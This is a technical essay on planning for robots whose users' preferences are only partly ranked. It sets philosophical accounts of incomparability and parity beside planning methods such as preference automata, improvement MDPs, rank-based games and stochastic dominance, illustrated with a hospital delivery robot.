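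If a ranking does exist, finding it still has value. In the earlier example with two equally likely utility functions, learning which was right was worth 1.5. The user has not worked out the ranking, but a senior doctor or a review of earlier patients' outcomes might reveal it. An inquiry with a one in five chance of doing so is worth up to 0.3.

### No comparison at all

Joseph Raz accepts all three judgements. Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) traces the current debate to his work in the 1980s. Raz calls two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not of equal value, and he uses the small improvement to test for incomparability. His reading fits a preorder exactly and requires neither a hidden ranking nor a new kind of comparison.

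It is hard to explain how anyone could choose between such options for a reason. Raz argues that if a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, someone who wants the pear can rationally choose it, because wanting it makes the choice reasonable without being part of the comparison. Chang objects that if wanting the pear matters, it should have counted from the start, and the pear would then have been better. She adds that if it doesn't matter, bringing it in changes the question. She concludes that choosing between truly incomparable options is not an exercise of reason, and calls it "plumping".

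### Parity

Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly than Raz, only for options that do not compare in any way. She thinks many of his examples do compare, by a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". In *Hard Choices* she defines the relations by whether the difference in value between two options is zero and whether it favours one of them.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is it greater than zero? | Chang's recommended response |
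|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | yes | yes | choose the better one |
| Equally good | no | no | pick either |
| On a par | no | yes | commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | there is no difference, not even zero | – | plump for either |

For example, lemon sorbet and apple pie may both be delicious, but in such different ways that neither is better, even though the difference between them is substantial.

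Chang's main argument for parity uses a chain of small changes. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one named Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so these two are comparable. Chang assumes that a slight change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Mozart is therefore comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and so on to Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but Mozart is not more, less or equally creative, there must be a fourth relation between them, which Chang calls parity.

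*Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) objects that the chaining argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". A similar argument seems to prove that one grain of sand is a heap, because removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. *Parity and Comparability* adds that the premise about slight changes may beg the question, since it allows very little incomparability.

Chang herself restricts that premise to cases in which one can balance the relevant considerations against each other. Suppose instead that nobody can trade one person's well-being against another's, and that one situation is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If each pair of numbers gives two people's well-being, the situations (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. Raising the 9 in (9, 10) to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a slight change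 has made the two situations comparable.

This exception matters for planners because a planner that uses several utility functions, and prefers an option only when all of them agree, follows much the same rule. L scores 10 on the function that favours the laboratory and 4 on the one that favours the ward, while M+ scores 7 and 9. Suppose the medicine slowly loses its strength, so that M+'s score on the ward's function falls. The pair stays unranked until that score reaches 4, and below 4 L is better. Within such a model, the chain cannot show that L and M+ are on a par. It might still show that they are on a par by the user's own values, if she can balance those values.

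### Vagueness of "better"

In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, John Broome argues that when neither option seems better, it is vague which is better. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and the purple definitely is not, but for some colours in between there is no definite answer.

Broome uses a standard treatment of vagueness, in which a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. If he is right about the robot's case, L is better than M+ on some precise versions of "better" and worse on others, while M+ is better than M on all of them. Planners who use a set of utility functions already have this structure.

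Broome's view has the advantage of explaining why gaps seem to come in degrees. If the robot brought the ward more and more extras, the delivery would seem to get closer to being better than the sample before it definitely was. On the vagueness reading, each extra makes the delivery better than the sample on more of the precise versions. If it is instead definite that neither is better anywhere in the gap, it is harder to say what increases with each extra.

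Broome also once relied on what he called the collapsing principle. In the robot's case, it implies that if M+ is definitely not better than L, but it is not definite that L is not better than M+, then L is definitely better than M+. The reasoning is that L has the stronger claim to being better. The principle rules out a range of outcomes that are definitely not better than L, worse than L or equally good, with borderline cases at its edges, because it would make each borderline case definitely better or definitely worse.

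Broome now accepts Luke Elson's counterexample to the principle. Suppose a traveller prefers any large country to any that is not large, and has no other preferences about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is indefinite whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome thinks the principle may still hold in common cases. Elson defends the vagueness reading without it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

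Chang's objection concerns how people may settle borderline cases. If Jack must call a man with thinning hair "bald" or "not bald", he can decide by tossing a coin, and he and Jill don't really disagree if she chooses the other label. But if they differ over whether keeping a particular promise is morally better than making many people happy, they do disagree, and tossing a coin does not answer the question. This seems to be a real difference, although a defender of Broome could reply that evaluative words are vague in a way that leaves room for argument. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, argues that a value comparison can involve both vagueness and incommensurability, so accepting some vagueness does not commit anyone to Broome's whole view.

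### What the robot can leave open

The robot can plan its trip without settling this debate. If Raz, Chang or Broome is right about L and M+, there is no hidden ranking that computation or further questions could reveal. The robot has a reason to keep looking only if the ignorance reading is right, so it needs the probability that a hidden ranking exists. If that probability is one half, the inquiry that would be worth 0.3 if a ranking certainly existed is worth 0.15.

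If "better" is merely vague, the hospital may stipulate a more precise meaning, much as a tax office might define "large company". If L and M+ are instead on a par or incomparable, stipulating a meaning would give the robot an instruction but would not make either delivery better.

### Rules for choosing among maximal options

Nothing beats L or M+, so any rule should exclude M and N and choose between those two. The easiest rule is to take either one, such as whichever comes first in the robot's memory. This takes no time and needs no extra information, but over many trips it can turn into a policy that nobody chose. If the laboratory always comes first, the robot will always choose it over the ward.

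A random draw avoids this. A fair coin would give the laboratory and the ward half of the contested trips each, on average. The draw should be between L and M+ only, because a draw among all four deliveries would select M or N half the time. Chang thinks a coin toss suits options that are equally good, but not a choice between careers that are on a par. She may be right about careers, but when two patients both need one robot, fairness is a reason for a draw even if their claims are not equally strong.

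The robot could also use a secondary criterion. Andersson and Herlitz note that a gap in one ranking leaves room for other considerations, such as which option fits best with earlier choices. For example, the robot might take the quicker delivery, which gives a predictable result that someone can check later. Chang's complaint about the pear applies here too, because if speed matters to the user, the original comparison should have included it. The designer can answer that speed matters only for choosing between deliveries that no other delivery beats.

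If L and M+ were equally good apart from speed, the quicker one would be better overall. But if they are unranked apart from speed, the time saved may be another small improvement that still leaves them unranked.

A secondary criterion can also make the robot look inconsistent. Suppose M takes 9 minutes, L takes 10, and M+ takes 12 because the robot has to collect the post. When only two deliveries are available, the robot chooses M over L and L over M+ because each is quicker than the alternative, but it chooses M+ over M because M+ is better. Each choice follows the rule, but anyone who reads the choices as preferences will find a cycle. With all four deliveries available, the robot should first find the maximal ones and then compare their times, which leads it to take L.

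Isaac Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) proposes security as a secondary criterion. Levi's rule first keeps the options that are best under at least one permissible way of weighing the conflicting values. If several remain, it selects the one whose worst possible result is least bad. Security normally concerns uncertain outcomes, but here every trip succeeds, so the robot has to apply maximin to its two utility functions instead, which again selects M+.

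Levi's rule applies security last, and this order affects which option it chooses. Suppose the robot could leave the sample and the medicine with a porter halfway, and that this scores 7.2 on both functions. No other delivery beats it on both functions, so it is maximal, and its lower score is higher than any other delivery's lower score. But under every weighted average of the two functions, either L or M+ scores at least 7.75, so Levi's rule excludes leaving both with the porter because it is never best. The weakness of using security here is that it compares L's 4 on the ward's function with M+'s 7 on the laboratory's. A user who can't rank the sample against the medicine may not accept that comparison either.

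### Commitment

In *Hard Choices*, Chang proposes that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to some feature of one of them. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to financial security, and so come to have most reason to be a lawyer, even though law was not the better career before she committed. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and she can withdraw it a moment later. It cannot override the reasons she already has, so no commitment could justify taking M when M+ was available. Chang allows that people may instead drift into an option without committing to anything.

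One might object that financial security already counted in the comparison, so committing to it counts it twice, just as Raz supposedly counted wanting the pear twice. Chang answers that one fact can provide two reasons if they have different sources, one in the fact itself and one in the person's will. Anyone who doubts that the will can create reasons will probably find the two cases alike.

Chang describes how people shape their own identities, so the rule does not transfer easily to a delivery robot. But the user or the hospital could make a commitment, for example to put pain relief first. The robot could then follow that commitment as a new instruction until they withdrew it.

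### Authority to decide

Letting the person affected decide serves a different purpose from finding out which delivery is better. Suppose the blood sample and the painkillers are for the same patient. He is the authority on how much his pain hurts, as the tea drinker is on taste. But a doctor probably knows more than he does about whether an earlier test result would change his treatment. It is still reasonable to let him choose between the deliveries, because his health is at stake.

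He has the right to choose whether or not he can tell which delivery is better. If no ranking exists and he says "the sample", the robot should do as he says, though "the medicine" would not have been a mistaken answer. The robot should record his answer as a decision about this trip, not as evidence of a ranking. If the robot considered only the value of information, it would not consult him, since no answer can reveal a ranking that does not exist, but this would ignore his claim to make the choice himself.

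If the sample and the medicine are for different patients, neither patient can properly decide for both. The hospital might give the decision to the nurse in charge. Her authority comes from her role, and she may know no more than the robot's user about which delivery is better. She could reasonably decide by tossing a coin.

### Filling the gap with a weight

Many designers would avoid this by combining the two utility functions into one score. If the laboratory's function has weight w and the ward's has weight 1 − w, the scores are the same averages as the earlier expected utilities, with w in place of the probability p.

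| Weight on the laboratory's function | L | M | M+ | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 | 7 | 8 | M+ |
| 0.62 | 7.72 | 6.76 | 7.76 | M+ |
| 0.63 | 7.78 | 6.74 | 7.74 | L |

Changing the weight from 0.62 to 0.63 reverses the choice between L and M+. Evidence about the user could improve an estimate of p, because only one of the two functions was hers. Here, both functions describe things she cares about. If she has no view on how to balance them, no evidence about her preferences can show that 0.63 is more accurate than 0.62.

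Equal weights are not neutral either. They tie L with M, so the choice between the sample and the medicine depends on the post. They would also make the robot adopt a new timetable that, on every trip, added 2 to the laboratory's score by speeding up diagnoses and took 1.9 off the ward's score by delaying pain relief. Yet nobody at the hospital has agreed that faster diagnoses are worth that much pain.

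Chang makes a related point about whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart comes out ahead on some weightings of the things that make an artist creative, but not on others. Choosing a weighting at random does not settle the question, because people can still disagree about which weighting is right.

A planner may still need a single weighted score to finish a calculation in time. It should then check how much the weight can change before the choice changes, and treat options as unranked if their order reverses within the range of weights the user would accept. It should not record an arbitrary weight as one of the user's preferences.

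### Is choosing a maximal option arbitrary?

A planner using maximal choice can still act when no option is best. Sen's advice for Buridan's ass, which had not finished comparing its haystacks, was to choose either one rather than starve. The same advice applies when the comparison is finished and the options cannot be ranked. L and M+ are both better than delivering nothing, so the robot has good reason to make one of the trips.

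It may still seem arbitrary to take L when M+ was just as acceptable. Sen discusses a man called Ashraf who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After careful thought, Ashraf ranks neither above the other and doesn't consider them equally bad. Yet he can rank many other pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. Sen argues that Ashraf has finished reasoning, because he has concluded that neither choice is at least as good as the other. He can reasonably save either Nineveh or the thousand people.

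Chang would reply that "not worse" is a reason to choose something only if the options compare in some way. Otherwise it means only that the comparison failed. This objection is somewhat persuasive when L and M+ are the only options. But when the robot could also deliver nothing (N), an ordinary comparison supports each trip, because each is better than N.

The robot has no reason to take L rather than M+. If it takes L and the ward asks why, it can truthfully answer that no available delivery was better and that a coin toss, a rule or a patient settled the choice. It should not say that the sample mattered more. It could not defend taking M in the same way, because M+ was available and better.

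## Planning for goals that are only partly ranked

Each trip of the hospital robot ends in one of four results: the sample (L), the medicine (M), the medicine with the post (M+) or nothing (N). Robots that work for longer rarely have so few possible results. Their users often care about a whole sequence of events, such as which rooms a robot cleaned, in what order, and whether it stayed out of the operating theatre. A temporal goal is a condition on such a sequence. Planners write these goals in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to "and", "or" and "not".

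For example, the robot bee in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* pollinates a garden. Its owner most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower. In the logic, this becomes "no daisies or orchids until the tulips are done, and some daisies or orchids after that".

In their 2022 papers, Kulkarni and Fu consider courses that go on forever, so they use only goals that can be achieved in a finite number of steps. "Eventually visit B" qualifies, because nothing after the visit can undo it. "Always stay out of the theatre" does not, because the robot could still go in later. The later papers consider courses that end, which allows both kinds of goal.

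### One course, several goals

A single course of action can satisfy several temporal goals. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a robot's user prefers a clean living room to a clean bedroom, but the robot can clean both if its battery lasts. Preferences are combinative when they rank goals that can be satisfied together, and exclusionary when they rank outcomes of which only one can happen. Some preferences have to be combinative. For example, if visiting both A and B is better than visiting A, a robot that achieves the better goal also achieves the lesser one.

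Ranking every combination of goals would avoid the complication but, as we saw, would take the user far too long. In the methods below, she compares only individual goals, so we need a rule for extending her comparisons to whole courses of action. The rule starts by listing the goals that a course satisfies and crossing out any that is worse than another on the list. The remaining goals are the course's most preferred goals.

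Crossing out goals can produce ties that users may not expect. If cleaning the living room is better than cleaning the bedroom, a course that cleans both rooms ties with one that cleans only the living room, because the two courses have the same most preferred goal. A user who would also like the bedroom cleaned has to add "clean both" as a goal and rank it above the living room.

### From comparisons to a preference automaton

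*Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* uses a cleaning robot to show how a planner can represent partly ranked goals. The robot's user ranks regions B and E above region A but does not rank B and E against each other.

For each goal, the planner first builds a small automaton, which is a set of states with a rule for moving between them as events occur. The automaton for "eventually visit B" has two states, "not yet" and "done", and moves from the first to the second when the robot enters B. Running the three automata side by side gives eight combined states, one for each set of regions the robot may have visited. The planner then groups these states by their most preferred goals.

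| Regions visited so far | Most preferred goals achieved |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| A | A |
| B, with or without A | B |
| E, with or without A | E |
| B and E, with or without A | B and E |

Finally, the planner draws an arrow from one group to another if the second is better. In this example, arrows lead from A to each of the three groups below it in the table, and no arrows connect those three. (The paper reports six groups besides the empty one, but its grouping rule as printed gives these four.) The combined states and the arrows form a preference automaton. Ties need no separate treatment because the planner can replace two equally good goals, such as B and C, with the single goal "B or C".

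The version in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* requires the goals to cover every possible course of events, so the planner adds a "none of these" goal if necessary, which the user then has to rank. If she doesn't rank it against any other goal, no course of events beats doing nothing, and a planner that accepts maximal options may leave the robot idle.

### Combining the automaton with the MDP

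The cleaning robot's MDP records its position and remaining battery, but not which regions it has visited. Two routes can therefore lead to the same MDP state even if only one passes through A. To keep track of visits, the planner combines the MDP and the automaton into a product, in which each state pairs an MDP state with an automaton state. The MDP gives the probabilities of the robot's next position, and the region the robot enters determines the automaton's next state. For example, if the robot enters B after visiting A, the automaton moves from "A" to "A and B".

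The robot can then choose its actions from the current product state alone, because that state contains everything about the past that matters to the goals. However, the product is larger than the original MDP. The bee's MDP has 10,460 states, and its product with a six-state automaton has 36,649. With n goals of the "eventually visit" kind, the automaton alone has 2ⁿ states.

### Comparing two courses

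The arrows depend on how the planner compares two sets of most preferred goals. Kulkarni and Fu count one course as strictly better than another if it meets two conditions:

- At least one of its most preferred goals is strictly better than one of the other course's.
- None of the other course's most preferred goals is strictly better than one of its own.

Two courses tie if their most preferred goals are the same, and all other pairs are unranked. As noted earlier, this rule leaves visiting both B and E unranked against visiting B alone.

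A more serious problem is that the rule can produce cycles. This example isn't from the paper but follows directly from the definition. Suppose there are six goals, a to f, and the user has said only that a is better than c, d is better than e, and f is better than b. These comparisons are consistent, since none of b, c and e is ranked above another goal. One course satisfies a and b, another c and d, and a third e and f. The user hasn't ranked the two goals in any course against each other, so both count as that course's most preferred goals.

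- {a, b} beats {c, d}, because a is better than c and neither c nor d is better than a or b.
- {c, d} beats {e, f}, because d is better than e and neither e nor f is better than c or d.
- {e, f} beats {a, b}, because f is better than b and neither a nor b is better than e or f.

If these are the only courses available, none of them is maximal, and a planner that keeps switching to a better one will never stop. The rule can therefore turn orderly comparisons between goals into cyclic comparisons between courses. Kulkarni and Fu call the result a preference model, although they define preference models as transitive.

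Even their own example of a robot that collects items breaks transitivity, though without a cycle. Its user prefers F to C and D to A, but has not ranked F against A or C against D. A course that collects C and then F beats one that collects A, C and D, because F is better than C. That second course beats one that collects only A, because D is better than A. But the course with C and F is unranked against the one with only A.

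*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* changes the rule so that one course is at least as good as another only if each of its most preferred goals is at least as good as some most preferred goal of the other. The resulting comparison is always transitive. If each of these goals in one course is at least as good as some goal in a second, and each in the second is at least as good as some goal in a third, then each in the first is at least as good as some goal in the third.

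The new rule avoids the cycle. {a, b} is no longer better than {c, d}, because b is not at least as good as either c or d. The other two comparisons fail in the same way, so all three courses are unranked.

However, the new rule gives a strange result for the cleaning robot. Visiting only B is at least as good as visiting B and E, since B is at least as good as itself. The reverse is false, because E is not at least as good as B. So under this rule the robot should strictly prefer to visit B and leave E dirty. Here {B, E} means that the robot has visited both. The rule might be reasonable if {B, E} meant that the robot would visit one of the two and nobody knew which.

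The user can again fix this by listing "visit both B and E" as a goal and ranking it above each of them. If she forgets, she gets an unranked pair under the 2022 rule and a ranking she would probably reject under the 2024 rule. The bee's owner doesn't have this problem, because every course satisfies exactly one of his four goals.

### When the robot cannot guarantee a particular goal

A planner that can compare courses still has to choose actions with uncertain results. If it simply pursues the best goal that the robot can achieve with probability one, it can choose the worse action, as Kulkarni and Fu show with a toy case. A robot has three goals, and two of them are better than the third. One action is certain to achieve the worst goal, and the other is certain to achieve one of the two better goals, but which one is random. A planner that checks the goals one at a time finds that it can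 guarantee only the worst, so it pursues that goal even though the other action always achieves a better one.

The hospital robot would face the same problem beside a lift that stops at either the laboratory or the ward, with no way to tell which. It can guarantee N by staying where it is. If it takes the lift, it is certain to complete either L or M+, but it can't guarantee which one.

Kulkarni and Fu solve this by tracking what the robot can guarantee. For each state, the planner lists the most preferred of the goals that the robot could achieve from there with probability one. A move is an improvement if some goal on the new list is strictly better than some goal on the old one, and a weakening if some goal on the old list is strictly better than some goal on the new one. A move can be both. Suppose the robot can guarantee either the sample with its paperwork (L+) or the medicine alone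 (M), and then the paperwork goes missing and the post turns up. The robot can now guarantee either the sample alone (L) or the medicine with the post (M+). This is an improvement because M+ is better than M, and also a weakening because L is worse than L+.

They then define two kinds of policy, which they call strategies, that never risk a weakening. A safe and positively improving (SPI) strategy has some chance of an improvement, while a safe and almost-surely improving (SASI) strategy makes an improvement with probability one. Taking the lift is a SASI strategy, because wherever it stops, the robot can then guarantee something better than N.

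The cleaning robot shows the difference between SASI and SPI strategies. In one cell, with four units of battery, it can guarantee neither B nor E, but moving west is certain to take it to one of them. Moving west is therefore a SASI strategy. With only two units, the robot can't guarantee a visit to any region, and no SASI strategy exists. Moving west is still an SPI strategy, because the robot may land in a cell from which it can be sure of reaching B or E.

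### The improvement MDP

To compute these strategies, Kulkarni and Fu build an "improvement MDP", which contains a marked and an unmarked copy of every product state. The robot enters the marked copy if its last move was an improvement and the unmarked copy otherwise. The planner removes every action that could cause a weakening. An SPI strategy is any policy with some chance of reaching a marked state, and a SASI strategy is any policy that is certain to reach one. Standard algorithms find SPI strategies in linear time and SASI strategies in polynomial time.

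After an improvement, the planner can look for another. It finds the marked states from which a further improvement is certain, then the states from which the robot is certain to reach one of those, and so on. This gives the number of improvements the robot can guarantee from each state.

Kulkarni and Fu tried this on the item-collecting robot, which moves on a five-by-five grid. At first only A, B and C are available. Collecting A or B makes D and E available, and collecting C makes E and F available. Some cells are slippery and may send the robot one cell north or south, so at the start it can't guarantee any particular item. If it goes north, it is certain to collect B or C and then a better item. If it goes south, it may collect A but then get stuck until its battery runs out. Under the SASI strategy the robot therefore goes north, while an SPI strategy allows either direction.

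The MDP had 3,600 states, and the improvement MDP had 7,200. The robot could guarantee at least one improvement from 768 states and two from 98. It had some chance of at least one from 926 states and of two from 167. These last two counts include any chance above zero, because a one-in-a-million chance of an improvement satisfies the definition of an SPI strategy as well as a near-certainty does. Distinguishing between them requires comparing outcome probabilities.

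The construction's safety check also has a gap. Kulkarni and Fu's definition requires that the robot never end up in a state that is a weakening of its starting state, but the improvement MDP compares only neighbouring states. Suppose the hospital robot can guarantee either L or M+. It leaves the post behind and heads for the laboratory, and can now guarantee only L. This isn't a weakening, because M+ is not better than L. It then takes the unpredictable lift and arrives at the ward with the medicine alone. This isn't a weakening either, because L is not better than M. But the two steps together are a weakening, because the robot could have guaranteed M+ at the start and ends up with M, which is worse.

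Kulkarni and Fu claim that their construction rules this out, but their proof checks only one step at a time. That would be enough if the preferences were complete, but when some pairs are unranked, the planner would have to store what the robot could guarantee at the start and compare every later state with that.

### Ranks and opponents

An opponent reduces what a robot can guarantee. Kulkarni and colleagues study games in which two players act at the same time, chance affects the result, and the players' preferences are exactly opposite. They compare outcomes by a number called rank. An outcome has rank 0 if no outcome is strictly better. The planner sets those outcomes aside, gives rank 1 to each remaining outcome if no other remaining outcome is strictly better, and repeats the process until every outcome has a rank.

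In the hospital example, L and M+ have rank 0, M has rank 1 and N has rank 2. A strictly better outcome always has a lower rank, but outcomes the user never compared, such as L and M, can also have different ranks. The planner has in effect adopted L ∼ M+ ≻ M ≻ N, one of the five completions of her preferences. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that rank does not capture everything about incomplete preferences, but they use it because planning with several utility functions would mean solving games with several objectives, which is computationally hard.

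The completion that rank produces depends on which outcomes are on the list. Without M+, M would also have rank 0 and tie with L. If the earlier delivery with the clean blanket is added, which is better than M+ but unranked against L, then L keeps rank 0 but M+ drops to rank 1. A robot that could guarantee either L or M+ now has to choose L, although nothing about the sample, the medicine or the post has changed. This is true even if an opponent can always keep the blanket away from the ward.

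Kulkarni and colleagues' algorithm first checks whether the player can guarantee an outcome of rank 0, whatever the opponent does. If not, it tries rank 1 or better, and so on until it finds the lowest rank the player can guarantee, then returns a strategy for it. Some rank always works, because the player can stop at once and keep the outcome it already has. The computing time grows with the number of ranks times the square of the game's size.

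This is a worst-case guarantee. No strategy could make the player certain of an outcome strictly better than one of the rank the algorithm finds, because any such outcome would have a lower rank. The paper's formal definition, "non-dominated almost-sure winning", also requires that, whichever opponent the player faces, no other strategy has a better worst result. The algorithm's strategy can fail this requirement. For example, it may secure only M because a competent opponent could take the post. If the actual opponent moves away instead, a riskier strategy would have delivered M+.

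Kulkarni and colleagues also argue that if both players use such strategies, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could improve its worst outcome by switching strategy alone. Their proof relies on a lemma that the two players' ranks add up to the same number for every outcome, but the hospital example contradicts it. For an opponent with the reverse preferences, N has rank 0, L and M have rank 1, and M+ has rank 2. The two players' ranks add up to 2 for M+, M and N, but to 1 for L. The equilibrium claim may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

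### A drone that should deliver less

In the paper's example, drone A delivers packages while drone B tries to obstruct it. They move on a five-by-five grid with some no-go cells. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the drone to a neighbouring cell. Either drone can attack the other if they are in the same cell. A has ten rounds to deliver up to three packages. It prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3, and prefers delivering both 2 and 3 to delivering only one of them. Delivering nothing is worst.

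Kulkarni and colleagues ask where A should start, given B's starting cell. From three of the cells, B can reach the packages first, so A can guarantee only rank 3, which means no deliveries. A can guarantee rank 0 from the cells where B can't stop it from picking up packages, so it should start in one of those. A designer could use the same calculation to decide where to put a depot.

But no goal covers delivering all three packages. That course has two most preferred goals, "package 1" and "packages 2 and 3". Under the 2024 comparison rule, delivering only package 1 is strictly better than delivering all three, just as visiting B alone was strictly better than visiting B and E. Delivering all three then has rank 1, delivering only package 2 or only package 3 has rank 2, and delivering nothing has rank 3. This fits the reported rank of 3 for no deliveries, which would be 2 under the 2022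 rule.

So a drone that follows these ranks should stop after delivering package 1, even if it has time to deliver the other two. The paper's conclusion about starting cells doesn't depend on this, since rank 0 is still a good result. But a real drone flown with the same preferences would leave the other two packages undelivered.

### Players with different preferences

Opponents' preferences are seldom exactly opposite. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* covers turn-based games without chance, in which the players' preferences may be the same, opposite or partly aligned. Combinative goals give partly aligned players a reason to cooperate. If one player wants the route to include the kitchen and the other wants it to include the living room, a route through both rooms satisfies both players. The equilibria then depend on whether a player needs the other's help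 to do better and whether the other is willing to give it.

Unranked pairs tend to make equilibria more common, because a player leaves an equilibrium only for something strictly better. A player who can't rank L against M+ has no reason to switch from either to the other. The paper recounts Sophie Bade's earlier result on games in which players choose once, simultaneously. Under certain conditions, the equilibria are exactly those that appear when each player adopts some completion of its preferences. A planner that treats every unranked pair as a tie uses only one of these completions, so it may miss equilibria that arise under others.

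The paper also claims that its games always have an equilibrium. *Privacy-aware Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered LTLf Objectives* (Probine, Kulkarni and Topcu, 2025) describes a game of the same general kind that has none. One player controls location a and wants the game to end at b, while the other controls b and wants it to end at a. Neither may keep the game going forever. Whoever is about to end the game would do better to wait a little longer, since the other player must eventually end it. Both papers restrict players to strategies that end the game, but they define these strategies differently, so the example may not refute the earlier claim as stated. It does show that the claim depends on how the strategies are defined. The conflict does not come from incomplete preferences, because both players rank the two outcomes.

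Probine and colleagues also drop the assumption that players know each other's preferences. For each proposed ending, each player reports the states from which it could force an ending it prefers. If some route to the proposed ending avoids all of those states, neither player can gain by leaving the route, because the other player can then prevent any ending that the player who left would prefer. The algorithm tries each possible ending and either finds an equilibrium or proves that none exists. In a test with four delivery locations, most preference relations led to the same reports as at least three others, so the reports did not reveal a player's exact preferences. The method does not yet formally guarantee privacy.

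### Giving up a choice the user could still make

All of these methods treat an unranked pair the same way, whatever the reason it is unranked. This matters most when a robot can still choose between two unranked goals. Suppose the hospital robot can guarantee either L or M+, and its user prefers one of them, but the robot doesn't know which. With the two equally likely utility functions used earlier, keeping both deliveries possible and asking her is worth 9.5 before subtracting the burden of the question. Taking M+ at once is worth 8, and taking a lift that is equally likely to stop at the laboratory or the ward is worth 7.5. None of these choices involves a weakening, so a safe strategy may include any of them.

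If the user has thought about it and no ranking exists, the lift is much less objectionable. It is like a coin toss between two acceptable deliveries, although a patient with a claim to decide might still object. If the robot hasn't finished comparing, the lift is risky for another reason. The robot may work out a minute later that the sample was better, which would mean that a move that passed the safety check was a weakening.

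Choosing by rank hides the gap even more thoroughly. Suppose there is no post today, so the robot can guarantee only L or M, but M+ is still on its list of outcomes. A planner that chooses by rank selects L, but if the candidate that favours the ward has a probability of 0.8, L is worth 5.2 on average and M is worth 7.6. A planner that kept only the ranks would have no reason to ask the user, because it would already count L as better.

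A small change to the safety check would help when the user might still rank a pair of goals. The planner could label the pair and count losing either goal as a weakening until she answers or a deadline arrives. The lift would then fail the check, because wherever it stopped, it would rule out one of the two deliveries.

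## Comparing policies with uncertain outcomes

When a robot can guarantee very little, its planner has to compare how likely different outcomes are. Suppose the hospital's corridors are busy and the robot has three policies. They lead to the sample (L), the medicine with the post (M+), the medicine alone (M) or nothing (N) with these probabilities.

| Policy | L | M+ | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
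| X | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

X is better than Y because the only difference is that X also brings the post whenever it brings the medicine. X and Z are harder to compare because Z fails less often but delivers the sample less often, and the user has not ranked the sample against the medicine.

### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance makes the judgement about X and Y precise. A set of outcomes is increasing if, for each outcome in it, it also contains every outcome that is at least as good. {M, M+} is increasing, but {M} is not, because it leaves out M+. One policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to produce an outcome in each increasing set, and more likely to do so for at least one of them. The robot's preferences have five increasing sets, not counting the empty set and the set of all four outcomes, which never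 distinguish two policies.

| Chance of ending in | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| {M+} | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| {M, M+} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| {L, M+} | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| {L, M, M+} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

X dominates Y. X has the higher chance in the first row and Z in every other row, so neither dominates the other. Y and Z are unranked for the same reason.

This method needs only the user's ranking of the outcomes and their probabilities, not numbers for how much she likes each one. In the earlier paper *Probabilistic Planning with Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2021), Fu defined a single "value of preference satisfaction" and maximised it within a fixed time. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu instead compare the probabilities directly and require only that the task eventually ends.

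### Three versions of dominance

Checking every increasing set is what *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* calls the strong order. The paper also uses two less demanding orders, which it takes from William Massey's work of 1987 on random processes:

- The weak order checks one set for each outcome x, containing everything at least as good as x.
- The weak* order also checks one set for each outcome x, containing everything except x and the outcomes that x is at least as good as.

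In the robot's case, the weak order uses only the sets {L}, {M+} and {M, M+}. It still agrees with the strong order, because each of the other two increasing sets is a union of two of these that don't overlap, so its probability is the sum of theirs.

The preferences in the robot bee example are less convenient. The owner's best outcome, p1, is for the bee to pollinate the tulips first and then another kind of flower. Next are p2, where it pollinates two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids, and p3, where it pollinates only tulips. He doesn't rank p2 and p3 against each other. The worst outcome is p4, where the bee pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing. The sets to check under the weak order are {p1}, {p1, p2} and {p1, p3}, which all contain p1.

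Suppose a risky policy achieves p1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in p4, while a safer policy is equally likely to achieve p1, p2 or p3. The risky policy has a probability of 0.7 of ending in each of the three sets, compared with 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67 for the safer one. It therefore dominates in the weak order, even though it has a 0.3 probability of the worst outcome, which the safer policy never produces. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, credits a case of this form to Jeffrey Russell, who used it to show that the usual definition of stochastic dominance goes wrong when some outcomes are unranked. Lederman instead splits each policy's probability into pieces and matches them, so that every piece of the better policy is at least as good as its partner and at least one is better. With finitely many outcomes, this gives the strong order.

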